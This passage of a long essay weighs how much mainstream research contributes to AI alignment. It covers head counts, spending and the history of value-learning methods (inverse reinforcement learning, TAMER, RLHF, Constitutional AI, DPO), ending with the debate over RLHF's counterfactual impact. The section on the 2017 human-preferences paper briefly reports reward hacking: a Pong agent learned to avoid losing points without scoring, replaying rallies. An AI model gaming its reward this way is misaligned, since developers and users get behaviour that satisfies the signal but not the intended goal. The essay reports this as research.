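| 0.3 | 2,970 | 594 | 59 |
| 0.1 | 990 | 198 | 20 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 20 | 2 |

Leech wanted a lower bound, and most of his other choices push the estimate down. He left out companies, non-technical research and the universities' best-known safety centres. He also gave academics no credit for having more senior people to train newcomers, or for their influence on students and policy. He concluded that academics in neighbouring fields contributed at least the same order of magnitude as the explicit safety field, but warned readers not to trust his model's averages.

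A less obvious choice probably pushes his estimate up. The model converts outside researchers into an equivalent number of explicit alignment researchers and adds the two groups together, which treats all outside work as a substitute for explicit alignment work. It can't represent a university result that makes an alignment researcher's work more valuable, or one that makes a missing piece of safety work more urgent.

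### What his critics disputed

The commenter who thought that alignment needs focused attention estimated that explicit safety work supplied about 70% of the total value, which implied a discount well above 80%. The exact discount depends on the head counts. If 110 explicit researchers produced 70% of the value, everyone else produced as much as another 47 such researchers would have. Dividing that among the 990 relevant researchers in the illustration makes each of them worth about 5% of an explicit one, a discount of 95%. The commenter still gave Leech's estimate a weight of around 30%, so the disagreement was over how much other researchers contribute.

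Leech listed nine pieces of mainstream work with implications for alignment, several of them methods of learning from human behaviour or feedback. The commenter pointed out that these nine had taken two decades, while the essay credited the explicit field with two more significant results in 2019 alone. That fits badly with the idea that the two groups contribute similar amounts. Leech answered that he had come across the nine by chance and knew little of the wider literature, so he expected there to be many more. Nobody in the discussion had a systematic count, and a list of results that alignment researchers consider significant would favour the problems they already work on.

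A commenter who deployed AI in hospital radiology thought Leech had missed a lot of commercial work. The commenter's team had to build extra models to catch scans unlike those in the training data, and every major company faced similar trouble. But the commenter also thought that over 90% of research on explaining AI decisions had very little value for understanding how the models work. Researchers were producing explanations that made users trust a system, often without checking whether the system deserved it. By that estimate, a large and fast-growing field that sounds highly relevant to safety has an SL below 0.1.

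Leech agreed with much of this. He said that weighting work by its value would be clearly better than counting heads, and that it would be good to break the control problem into parts and see where indirect work helps least. He didn't do so because the number of adjustable inputs in his model already made him nervous. He also identified a disagreement over how well general AI research skills transfer to alignment, where he had assumed medium to high transfer. Looking back over the responses, he wrote that "the numbers are wrong and the argument is sound".

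Ben Todd of 80,000 Hours noted that counting indirect help should lower AI safety's rank among problems only if AI safety gets more of that help than other problems do. Leech replied that the absolute amount matters too, because people planning their own work need to know whether thousands of capable researchers are about to join them. Leech's point is more relevant to someone who has already chosen alignment and is deciding which project to work on.

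Leech still considered the alignment field neglected because it was extremely small compared with investment in AI capabilities. He expected academics to do more alignment work as AI became more powerful, and thought they might eventually outstrip the explicit alignment field. He also warned that this trend could fail if people like him declared victory too early and discouraged investment.

### People and money in 2025 and 2026

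The explicit field has grown several times over since then. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) found 620 full-time equivalents (two half-time people count as one) working on technical AI safety at 68 active organisations in September 2025. The author used Google Search and an AI research tool to find organisations, then estimated staff numbers from their websites. A curve fitted to the data gives growth of 21% a year.

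A commenter who works on technical safety at a university objected that this really measures how many people work at AI safety organisations. Some academics work almost entirely on safety without using the label, and the list contained few Chinese institutes. Other errors inflate the count, since not everyone at a safety organisation works on safety, and the list includes Apart Research twice, with 10 people and with 40. The commenter expected the undercounting to outweigh the overcounting, which seems right.

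The gaps are largest at the big companies. The same list gives Anthropic 40 people, Google DeepMind 30 and OpenAI 15. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a summary of Olson's (2026) Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, reports that she counted about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at those three companies and xAI, or 3.4%. The summary mentions about 200 people at OpenAI, compared with 15 in the other list. The difference probably comes from what counts as safety. Olson's counting method is not public, and her total may include people who test products for abuse or write policy, as well as alignment researchers.

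A third source gives shares consistent with hers. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), which Leech worked on, gives estimates for safety teams at five large AI developers that range from under 1% to under 5% of staff. The survey relies on public information, and its compilers spent only about two hours on each entry.

The most important number in that survey for value learning is Arb Research's estimate that more than 500 full-time equivalents, "in some sense", work on iterative alignment, which means adjusting a language model by optimising its output. RLHF is one example, and at most AI companies the teams that do it are the ones that turn a trained model into a product. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* lists only one organisation under value learning, the Meaning Alignment Institute, which has three people. Whether value learning has three researchers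 or more than 500 depends mostly on whether the product teams count. Many of them would count as mainstream researchers under the test of whether concern about catastrophe prompted the work.

Counts of AI researchers as a whole vary even more because they cover different groups. CSET's *Identifying the AI Development Workforce* (2026), from a policy research centre at Georgetown University, estimates that about 519,000 people in the United States were developing AI systems in March 2026. It used a classifier to identify AI development jobs in job advertisements, then used employee profiles to estimate how many people held such jobs. The total includes people who deploy and scale systems, most of whom probably publish no research. Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (2026) covers a much narrower group, reporting 25,677 authors on the 5,823 papers accepted by the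 2025 NeurIPS conference, one of the field's most selective. That count excludes people who published only elsewhere that year and people whose employers kept their work private.

Neither figure directly updates Leech's count of academics, but counts of papers suggest that academic research has grown a lot. The Prompt Index's *The ChatGPT Effect on AI Research Networks* summarises a study of the AI category of a large preprint server, which received about 12,500 papers in 2021 and 44,800 in 2025. In 2025, university researchers alone wrote 18,335 papers, company researchers alone wrote 2,594, and the two groups together wrote 7,441. The study could not classify the remaining 16,462. Leech had put commercial research at about a tenth of academic research by number of papers. The 2025 ratio of company-only to university-only papers is still close to that, at 14%, but companies contributed to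 about a third of the papers that the study could classify.

Spending estimates are less reliable than head counts. *Safety Spending at Scale*, an online reference page, puts global spending on AI safety at roughly $700 million to $1.25 billion a year, against more than $100 billion for AI capabilities, and says the answer depends heavily on what counts as safety. Dividing the safety spending by 620 people gives $1.1 million to $2 million per person, so the estimate probably includes staff or computing that the head count misses.

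The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress* (2026) reports $285.9 billion of private AI investment in the United States in 2025. This overstates spending on research, because AI companies also spend money on data centres and sales staff. Arb Research gives Google DeepMind's reported spending in 2024 as £1.3 billion, which excludes most of its costs, such as the computing for its Gemini models. Even this partial figure for one company is higher than the top estimate for the whole safety field.

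### From head counts to one more researcher

Leech's model estimates how much outsiders contribute in total. To get from there to the value of one more researcher, a funder needs an assumption about how quickly returns diminish. A common and fairly cautious one is that every doubling of effort brings the same amount of progress. The value of adding one person is then proportional to

1 / (explicit researchers + outside researchers, converted into equivalents)

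The table below shows how much outside work lowers the value of one more alignment researcher, compared with a world where outsiders contribute nothing. It uses 620 as the number of explicit researchers, with the same illustrative values of C, S and CS and the same 80% discount as before.

| Outside field | SL | Outside equivalents | Fall in the value of one more researcher |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
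| 25,677 NeurIPS authors | 0.01 | 6 | 1% |
| 25,677 NeurIPS authors | 0.1 | 56 | 8% |
| 519,000 US AI developers | 0.01 | 114 | 16% |
| 519,000 US AI developers | 0.1 | 1,142 | 65% |

The last row overstates the outside contribution, since it assumes that half a million developers each do as much relevant research as an academic. Even so, one more alignment researcher's work would keep about a third of its value. This helps explain how Leech could find a large outside contribution and still call the field neglected. If a problem is important enough, dividing the value of work on it by three may not change anyone's decision.

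A serious weakness of the calculation is that, under this assumption, progress continues forever at a declining rate and nobody finishes. People who argue that others will solve value learning anyway expect them to finish, and the number of people in a field is weak evidence of whether they will. If companies are going to fix the length bias in reward models next year, an alignment researcher who fixes it this year gets it done only a year sooner, even if she was the only person outside the companies working on it.

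An average over all of AI safety also doesn't show which parts outside researchers help. The earlier illustration had 110 explicit researchers and outside work equivalent to 198 more. Suppose that half of the explicit researchers study how to fit reward models to people's ratings, half study how to judge work that people cannot check, and all the useful outside work bears on the first topic. The first topic then has the equivalent of 253 researchers and the second has 55. If the two topics matter equally and are equally hard, one more person adds more than four times as much to the second as to the first.

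The real difference may be larger. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* lists four people at Christiano's Alignment Research Center, which set out the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, compared with the 500 or more people adjusting models' outputs. Researchers elsewhere study related questions, so the true ratio is well below 125 to 1. Some of the gap also reflects difficulty, because a topic may have few researchers when nobody knows how to make progress on it. Before paying for a fifth person at such a centre, a funder would want to know what that person could try that the first four have not.

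## Who produced the main methods of value learning

If premise 1 is right, many value learning methods should have come from people who weren't worried about catastrophe. This is mostly what happened. Roboticists, researchers modelling taxi routes and a company that makes maps all had reasons to infer what people want. The major exception is the work that scaled up learning from human judgements to large neural networks, since some of the researchers who did it were worried about advanced AI.

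### A formula from 1952

Many of these methods use the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each option a score and predicts which of two options a person will pick:

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(b) − r(a)))

Here r(a) and r(b) are the scores, and exp(x) means e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. When the scores are equal, the chance that the person picks a is 50%. When a scores 1 point higher than b, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and 1 divided by 1.37 gives a 73% chance. A gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Adding 10 points to both scores doesn't change the prediction, which depends only on the gap. The formula for the traveller's hotel choices was a case of this model, with each hotel's score calculated from its price and reviews.

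A statistician uses the formula to find the scores that make people's observed choices most likely. If 73 out of 100 people prefer a to b, a's score is about 1 point higher. A reward model can also score answers that nobody has rated, because it is a neural network that computes the score from the text. Suppose the network's score for a is 1 point higher than its score for b. The penalty is −log(0.73), or 0.31, if a rater picks a, and −log(0.27), or 1.31, if the rater picks b. Training adjusts the network to reduce the total penalty over all the comparisons, so choices to which it assigned a low probability change it the most.

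### Inferring a reward from behaviour

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, and a programmer normally writes the reward function that sets how much each outcome is worth. In *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (1998), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, proposed inferring the reward function from behaviour instead. This became known as inverse reinforcement learning. Russell wanted to understand the behaviour of people and animals, whose reward functions nobody can observe. The idea had precedents outside AI. The control theorist Rudolf Kalman posed a version of the problem in 1964, and economists later worked on another, called structural estimation.

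*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) gave the first algorithms for the method. Ng and Russell expected it to be useful for learning skills from an expert and for finding out what a natural system is optimising. They also found that many reward functions explain the same behaviour. If every outcome is worth zero, for instance, then anything a person does is optimal. To choose among these functions, they preferred those under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. A computer can find such a function efficiently, but the preference for a wide margin is a rule of thumb and is not evidence of what the person really wants.

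*A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) credits Russell with the observation that a reward function carries over to new circumstances better than a learned set of actions. For example, if a road closes, a robot that has learned that a driver dislikes motorways can plan another route for her, but a robot that has only memorised her turns can't.

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied the method to real drivers. The team, at Carnegie Mellon University, wanted to predict which routes drivers would take and to recommend good ones. They collected location data from 25 Yellow Cab drivers in Pittsburgh over 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles. Their model allows for imperfect drivers by giving every possible route some probability:

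P(route) = exp(reward of the route) / Z

Z is the sum of exp(reward) over all the routes, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. With only two routes, the probability formula is the Bradley–Terry formula. A route's reward depends on 22 weighted features, such as miles of motorway and the number of hard left turns. The algorithm predicts how often drivers would meet each feature under the current weights, and adjusts the weights until the predictions match what the real drivers did. Many sets of probabilities would produce the same match, and "maximum entropy" means choosing the one that adds no preference between routes beyond what the match requires.

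Suppose three routes across town are equally good, and two of them start with the same turn. Some earlier methods treated each turn as a separate choice, so they gave the third route a 50% chance and the other two 25% each. The maximum-entropy method gives each route a one-in-three chance. On trips the model had not seen, its most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver actually took, compared with 72.4% for a model that picked the fastest route.

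Ziebart and colleagues also proposed ordinary product uses for their model, which were warning drivers about traffic without asking where they were going and saving fuel in hybrid cars.

### The method at Google Maps

Google took up the same application fifteen years later, on a far larger scale. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) describes a system that learns travellers' preferences from the routes they took while using navigation. The Pittsburgh team had a road network of just over 300,000 segments and trained on about 1,850 trips, after discarding poor data and setting most trips aside for testing. Google's researchers had a network of about 200 million segments and trained on 110 million routes.

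Most of the work went into reducing the computation this requires. The maximum-entropy method has to consider every path to the destination, which is slow on a large map. Google's version considers all the paths for a limited number of steps, then assumes that the traveller follows the best route from there. A limit of 10 steps gave the most accurate routes in the test cities, and training was 70% faster than with the maximum-entropy method. The researchers suggested that people may plan similarly, weighing nearby alternatives and approximating further on. They also divided the world into regions and trained a separate model for each. The final training run took 1.4 GPU-years, the work one graphics processor would do in 1.4 years.

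The researchers compared the result with a system that chose the fastest route after applying hand-tuned penalties for features such as U-turns and unpaved roads. The share of driving routes that exactly matched the route the traveller took rose by 15.9%, from about 43% to about 50%. For mopeds and other two-wheelers, which they could test only in selected cities, the gain was 24.1%.

It is less clear how much of this gain came from learning what people value. The largest version had 360 million adjustable numbers because it gave every road segment its own reward on top of the one computed from the segment's features. In nine test cities, these individual rewards raised exact matches from 46.3% to 50.3%, while the new algorithm beat the maximum-entropy method by only 0.2 percentage points when both used the same kind of reward model. Some of the individual rewards corrected errors in the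 map. In Nottingham, for example, the map wrongly marked a road as private because it had a gate, which was never closed. The model learned to give that segment a high reward because drivers kept using it.

For a mapping company, this is as good as learning a preference, since both improve its directions. The researchers acknowledged that their system would inevitably learn some rewards that don't reflect what users really want. Still, this project is the clearest case for premise 1, because Google had a commercial reason to infer people's preferences, spent money on doing so, and would have had reason to do it without any concern about AI risk.

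### Russell turns to alignment

The purpose of a line of research can change even when the same people continue it. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), Russell and three other Berkeley researchers redesigned inverse reinforcement learning to address what they called the value alignment problem. The paper opens with a 1960 warning from the mathematician Norbert Wiener about machines whose operation people cannot effectively interfere with.

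They pointed out that a robot shouldn't simply adopt the reward function it infers. A robot that watches someone in the morning may learn that she wants coffee, but it shouldn't start wanting coffee for itself. In their version, the person and the robot play a game in which both receive the person's reward, but only she knows what it is. This gives the robot a reason to learn what she wants and gives her a reason to teach it.

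In one of their examples, a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and a robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. Suppose she values a paperclip at 0.51 and a staple at 0.49. If she considers only her own two items, she makes two paperclips, worth 1.02. A robot that began with no idea of her preferences will probably conclude that she likes paperclips a good deal more than staples, and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. But if she makes one of each, worth 1.00, a robot that expects her to teach can infer that she is nearly indifferent and make 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.02 on her own items and gains 4.1 on the robot's. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning leaves out this kind of teaching, because it models people as behaving as if nobody were learning from them.

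Hadfield-Menell and colleagues justified their work by its long-term importance for AI's relationship to humanity and its short-term usefulness for products such as self-driving cars and personal assistants. The long-term reason suggests a focus on alignment, while the short-term one would suit a mainstream grant application. It is hard to tell from the paper whether they would have done the project without the long-term reason.

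### Teaching by approval

Inverse reinforcement learning needs someone who can demonstrate the task, but people can often tell whether a task is going well even when they can't do it themselves. *TAMER* (Knox and Stone, 2008), from the University of Texas at Austin, introduced a method that learns from these judgments. A person watches the system work and signals approval or disapproval. The system learns to predict these signals, then takes the action it predicts the person will like most. It doesn't plan for future approval, because the trainer has presumably already considered where each action will lead.

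Knox and Stone tested TAMER on the game Tetris. By its third game, TAMER was clearing about 66 lines, while the best of the other methods they compared was clearing 5. Human feedback made learning quick, but TAMER stopped improving at a modest level. Some methods that learned without a trainer did far better when given much longer, and one reached about 586,000 lines a game after 3,000 games.

They wanted to let people without technical training pass on their knowledge with little effort. They noted that long periods of trial and error can wear out a robot or lose money. They also saw that the right behaviour for a system that serves people may depend on whom it serves, which is close to the traveller's problem. According to *Peter Stone's Selected Publications*, a later study found that lay users could train TAMER systems in two settings without defining a reward function.

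The US Army Research Laboratory had its own reason to develop the method further, and later worked with the university on a version called Deep TAMER. Machine Design's *The Future of Robotic Feedback Deep Learning* describes Deep TAMER's purpose as letting human operators give autonomous robots feedback in real time.

From about 2011, other academics in France, Germany, the United States and elsewhere developed preference-based reinforcement learning, in which people give comparisons instead of approval. A person sees two attempts at a task and picks the better one, and the system works out a reward function or a way of behaving that fits the choices. The early experiments were small. Some relied on features that programmers had chosen by hand, and one influential study used simulated people.

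### Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences

Six researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Christiano and Leike, scaled this up to modern neural networks in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). They acknowledged that others had tried the basic approach and said their algorithm followed the same outline as work by Riad Akrour and colleagues from 2012 and 2014. They described their own contribution as making the approach work on much more complex behaviour.

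The method repeats three processes, which run at the same time:

1. The system acts in a game or simulation and learns to collect as much predicted reward as it can.
2. A person watches pairs of video clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and says which is better.
3. A second neural network learns from these choices to predict reward, using the Bradley–Terry formula.

The researchers adjusted the formula by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time. With a reward gap of 1, the predicted chance that a person will choose the better clip falls from 73% to 71%. That chance never rises above 95%, however large the gap, so a single careless answer has less effect on the scores.

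With 700 comparisons, the method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robotics tasks, although it never saw the true reward. A simulated one-legged robot learned to backflip from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time. The researchers chose this task because it was unclear how to write a reward function for it by hand. Results on Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each, were mixed. The system did not get past the first level of Qbert, where short clips can be confusing to judge, but it beat one standard method at the driving game Enduro because people rewarded any progress towards passing other cars.

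One experiment produced a clear case of reward hacking. The researchers collected all the comparisons for the tennis-like game Pong at the start of training, instead of collecting more as the system improved. The reward model captured only part of the goal, so the system learned to avoid losing points but not to score them. It sometimes played the same rally over and over. Fresh feedback during training helped prevent this.

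The cost was low enough to change what other researchers could attempt. For the Atari games, 5,000 comparisons took about five hours, or $36 of labour at the US minimum wage, and the computing cost about $25. Because the two costs were already comparable, the researchers thought further savings on human feedback would bring diminishing returns.

Christiano and colleagues said their work was meant to serve both usefulness and safety. They wanted to train systems on tasks whose goals are hard to specify, and they linked that difficulty to concerns that AI systems' objectives might not match people's values. Christiano later explained his motive more fully in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He was interested in more ambitious methods, such as amplification, that might let people supervise systems they couldn't easily judge. These methods all depend on learning from expensive human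 evaluations, which most machine-learning researchers he spoke to before 2017 thought impractical. He worked on RLHF partly to show that learning from such evaluations was practical, so that people would take an interest in its deeper problems.

The method spread quickly. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) describes a 2018 extension that first trained the system on human demonstrations and then treated them as better than anything the system did itself. Extending the method to language was more important.

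### From summaries to assistants

Christiano had planned to apply RLHF to language models by the first half of 2018. In mid-2017, he and Alec Radford, a colleague at OpenAI, built a prototype, but it didn't look promising enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving joined OpenAI that year, hoping to start with RLHF and then move beyond it to debate between AI systems. He put together a larger team, which finished its first project on language models in 2019. After Irving left for DeepMind, Christiano took over the team and improved RLHF until it seemed ready for products. Some team members began applying it to products, in what became a separate team led by Ryan Lowe.

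That effort led to InstructGPT, which OpenAI described in 2022. Contractors wrote examples of good answers, and OpenAI trained a version of GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked sets of four to nine answers from best to worst. Ranking nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons, so this was an efficient way to collect data for a reward model. OpenAI otherwise followed the standard RLHF recipe. Raters preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

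OpenAI presented its RLHF work as alignment research because it made models follow users' intentions more closely. OpenAI also offered the models to customers, who wanted models that did what they asked, so by then the same project served both alignment and commercial purposes. Christiano's account shows why he began the work, but not why every later manager or engineer continued it, or whether RLHF would have arrived without researchers like him.

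Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI in late 2022 to reduce the need for people to label harmful answers. The developers wrote a list of principles. In the first stage, a language model answered a provocative question, criticised its answer against one of the principles, and rewrote it. The developers then trained the model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, the model compared pairs of answers using the principles, and its choices became training data for a reward model. People still compared answers for helpfulness.

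One of Anthropic's stated aims was an alignment aim, to make supervision scale as AI systems become more capable. Another was to train an assistant that would explain its objections to harmful requests instead of being evasive, which makes for a more pleasant product. Using fewer human labels also saves money. Anthropic gives safety as its reason for existing, but its method became useful to a competitor with different priorities. In December 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported using a constitutional approach to train its V3 model, with the model's own votes as feedback.

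### How DPO removes the separate reward model

By 2023, RLHF worked well, but its several stages made it complex to run, and training was often unstable. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) found a way to train the language model directly on human comparisons. The method, DPO, came from Stanford University.

p(a) is the trained model's probability of giving answer a to a particular question, and p₀(a) is the starting model's probability of giving the same answer.

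1. Standard RLHF maximises average reward minus β times the distance from the starting model. Mathematicians already knew the best solution:

   p(a) = p₀(a) × exp(r(a)/β) / Z

As with the taxi routes, Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Computing it would require summing over every possible answer to the question, which would take far too much compute.

2. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the two probabilities:

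   r(a) = β × log(p(a)/p₀(a)) + β × log Z

3. The Bradley–Terry formula needs only the difference between two rewards. Since Z is the same for both answers to a question, it cancels:

   r(a) − r(b) = β × log(p(a)/p₀(a)) − β × log(p(b)/p₀(b))

4. Putting this difference into the Bradley–Terry formula predicts people's choices from the language model's own probabilities. No separate reward appears in it:

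   P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(β × log(p(b)/p₀(b)) − β × log(p(a)/p₀(a))))

5. The developer adjusts the language model to make the choices that people actually made as likely as possible under this formula.

Suppose β is 0.5, and training has doubled the model's probability of giving answer a and halved its probability of giving answer b. The implied reward gap is 0.5 × log(4), or about 0.69, so the model predicts that people will prefer a to b two-thirds of the time. If two-thirds of raters do prefer a, the model fits the data for this pair. If more do, training will further raise the probability of a relative to b.

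DPO still has a reward, now encoded in the language model's probabilities, which is why the paper's subtitle calls a language model "secretly a reward model". Rafailov and colleagues also showed that, under mild assumptions, DPO can represent any set of preferences that a Bradley–Terry reward model can. It also pools disagreements in the same way, so in the earlier example of short and detailed answers, a perfect fit with DPO would favour the majority's choice just as heavily. DPO made the standard objective easier to optimise without changing whose preferences it reflected or whether raters could judge the answers.

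In tests on summarising forum posts, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for standard RLHF. People comparing the two methods directly preferred DPO's summaries 58% of the time. The evidence for dialogue was weaker. The researchers couldn't get a publicly available RLHF model to beat a smaller language model without any preference training, so they compared DPO with a cruder method that generates 128 answers and picks the one a reward model scores highest. DPO did about as well or better. Their largest model had 6 billion parameters, and they left open how DPO would behave in larger models or when trained too far.

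Other developers took up DPO because it was simpler. Meta used it in 2024 to train its Llama 3 models. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) lists simpler implementation and more stable training among DPO's benefits. Both matter to a company on a tight schedule and to a university group with few GPUs.

DPO supports premise 1, but the Stanford team that developed it also depended on earlier alignment work. Their dialogue experiment used about 170,000 conversations, labelled with people's preferences, that Anthropic had released. Their summarisation data came from OpenAI's earlier RLHF research. Mainstream and alignment-focused work complemented each other in this case, because the data made it much easier to show that the simpler method worked.

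### Reward models and rubrics in 2025

Separate reward models remained useful after DPO because they can score new answers throughout training and help developers choose among several answers from a finished system. By 2025, companies and research institutes around the world were working on better reward models.

DeepSeek and Tsinghua University built a reward model that writes principles for judging the answers to each question, then critiques the answers by those principles and scores each one. Repeating this several times and combining the scores makes the result more accurate. Skywork, another Chinese company, trained more conventional reward models on about 26 million comparisons that people and AI systems had checked together. These models are small enough for many outside researchers to run.

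Scale AI, an American company that sells training data, worked on rubrics. A rubric is a checklist for a particular question, and a language model checks whether an answer meets each item. A rubric for a request for travel advice might give 5 points for staying within budget, 3 for asking about dates and 2 for mentioning baggage fees. An answer that does only the first two earns 8 points out of 10, and reinforcement learning can use 0.8 as its reward. Rubrics help with advice or writing, where a program can't check the answer as it can in arithmetic. They also show people what the system is rewarded for, although an answer can satisfy every item and still be bad if the rubric leaves out something important.

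Developers also need to know which reward models to trust. In 2025, the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, published RewardBench 2, a benchmark in which reward models mostly have to pick the best of four answers. Models scored about 20 percentage points lower on it than on the institute's first version, which used pairs of answers. Better tests like this are useful to anyone who trains a language model.

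### Who opened each line of work and who scaled it

| Method | Who developed it | Stated purpose | Who took it up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inverse reinforcement learning (1998–2000) | Berkeley | Learning skills from experts and explaining natural behaviour | Researchers in robotics, healthcare and other fields |
| Maximum-entropy version (2008) | Carnegie Mellon | Predicting and recommending drivers' routes | Google Maps |
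| TAMER (2008) | University of Texas at Austin | Letting people without technical training teach machines | US Army Research Laboratory, with the university |
| Preference-based reinforcement learning (from about 2011) | University groups in several countries | Learning tasks without a hand-written reward function | OpenAI and DeepMind |
| Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (2016) | Berkeley | Value alignment and more usable robots | Christiano and colleagues called their 2017 method an instance of it |
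| Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences (2017) | OpenAI and DeepMind | Training on goals that are hard to specify, and reducing misalignment | OpenAI's language-model teams |
| InstructGPT (2022) | OpenAI | Making models follow users' intentions | OpenAI's products |
| Constitutional AI (2022) | Anthropic | Harmless assistants with less human labelling | DeepSeek, among others |
| DPO (2023) | Stanford | A simpler and more stable alternative to RLHF | Meta and many researchers |
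| New reward models, rubrics and benchmarks (2025) | DeepSeek with Tsinghua, Skywork, Scale AI, the Allen Institute for AI | More accurate rewards and better ways to compare them | Developers training language models |

University researchers started most of these lines of work, usually for reasons unrelated to catastrophe, which is good evidence for premise 1. Companies did more of the scaling, which needs a lot of data and computing. Google scaled up inverse reinforcement learning for a product. People concerned about alignment led much of the work to extend preference learning from small experiments to neural networks and then to language models. They did this inside companies that also expected to make money. Once preference learning had proved effective, universities and commercial laboratories improved it without further encouragement from the alignment field.

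Mainstream research gets most of the credit if only inventions count, but alignment researchers get considerably more if the count includes the steps that turned academic methods into practical ones. Leech's list in *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* shows how much the answer depends on which work is classed as mainstream. He counted inverse reinforcement learning from 2004 to 2016 as mainstream work with implications for alignment. Including the method's first algorithms, which came before 2004, would strengthen his case. But 2016 is also the year Russell and his colleagues explicitly applied the method to value alignment, so the list may include some work that the alignment field inspired.

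In several cases, the researchers' publications don't establish why they did the work. In the paper that introduced DPO, Rafailov and colleagues wrote that selecting a model's behaviour is crucial to making AI "safe, performant, and controllable", which could express a serious concern about advanced AI or be a conventional opening. Their acknowledgements mention a Stanford programme on learning, the university's institute for human-centred AI and the US Office of Naval Research. DPO would make sense without any worry about catastrophe, so it passes the test for mainstream research, but that doesn't show what motivated each of the six authors.

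The motives behind a paper with several authors are also hard to establish, even when one author has explained his own. Christiano wrote *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* to defend the work against critics who thought it had done harm, so he had reason to stress its benefits for safety. His account is still credible, since he had first written about the topic in 2015 and the 2017 paper cited concerns about misalignment. But it doesn't show what his co-authors wanted, or what their employers hoped to gain by paying for the project.

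## Would RLHF have come without alignment researchers?

RLHF is the best-documented test of the claim that others would have done alignment researchers' work anyway. They did much to scale it up, and OpenAI then used it to train ChatGPT, one of the most successful software products ever. Christiano, who led the early work, later publicly debated a critic about how much difference that work had made, and both gave numerical estimates.

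### From a 2015 post to ChatGPT

Christiano first wrote about training AI systems on human evaluations in 2015. When he joined OpenAI full-time in 2017, he considered starting with simulated feedback, in which a program would stand in for the human judge. His manager, Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, persuaded him that real human feedback would be more convincing. The resulting 2017 paper described using human feedback to teach a simulated robot to backflip.

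Applying RLHF to language models took longer. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano estimates that his schedules for this work, and for building an early version of amplification by the end of 2018, were about 2.5 times too optimistic. Irving's team had to build a lot of infrastructure for its first project because OpenAI was still developing GPT-2. Christiano left OpenAI at the start of 2021, and Leike took over the team. OpenAI released InstructGPT in early 2022 and ChatGPT that November.

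More than five years passed between the 2017 paper and ChatGPT. Any company could have read the paper and copied its method in that time.

### Christiano's case for starting early

Christiano thinks RLHF would have happened sooner or later. The idea is simple, and the commercial reasons to try it grew as language models improved. He told Dwarkesh Patel, in *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover* (2023), that his work on it was "mostly a case of acceleration". He cited John Schulman, whose team built ChatGPT, as evidence. Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning and had turned to language models after GPT-3's success, so Christiano expected that he would have come up with RLHF or something equally good. If no one had developed RLHF, Christiano thought, cruder methods would most likely have worked just as well.

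He did it early so that researchers could move on to harder problems. It is difficult to study how RLHF fails, or to persuade anyone that it will, before somebody has built it. Much of the earlier alignment research mattered only if RLHF needed impractical amounts of human feedback, so finding out that it didn't helped researchers choose better problems. Engineers also needed practice at turning more ambitious proposals, such as debate, into working systems.

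He thought the downside was small. In a footnote added long after he published the post, he made a "wild" guess that his work on RLHF and early language models had put him among the 100 people who did most to speed up AI between 2017 and 2020, but not among the top 10. He guessed that he had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent during those years. Over four years, 0.2% to 0.4% is about 3 to 6 days, which matches his estimate that he brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days.

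Christiano found the objection about the benefit of his work on RLHF most compelling. Most of the research that was supposed to follow RLHF, including debate, worked poorly on GPT-3 and started to work only on later models. He had expected interesting results from models the size of Curie, a smaller version of GPT-3, but he was wrong by a factor of about 100. He could have waited for others to develop RLHF and spent the intervening years on approaches that suited small models.

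### Habryka's reply

Soon after ChatGPT came out, Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion site LessWrong, challenged Christiano in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. Habryka thought RLHF was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3 and had removed a commercial bottleneck. Developers could use it to train for many kinds of goals, including avoiding controversial statements, which he considered the biggest problem with earlier chatbots.

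He also doubted that RLHF had been inevitable. By his count, no other capabilities-focused lab except Anthropic had set up its own RLHF pipeline by the time ChatGPT was released, and he discounted Anthropic because many of its staff had come from OpenAI. He put the gap between GPT-3 and ChatGPT at a year and a half, but it was closer to two and a half years, which strengthens his argument.

Christiano replied that GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT, was considerably more capable than GPT-3. He attributed ChatGPT's success mainly to an easy chat interface and to a public that hadn't realised how good language models had become. He thought supervised training, where a model learns to imitate good conversations without any reward model, would have had a very similar effect.

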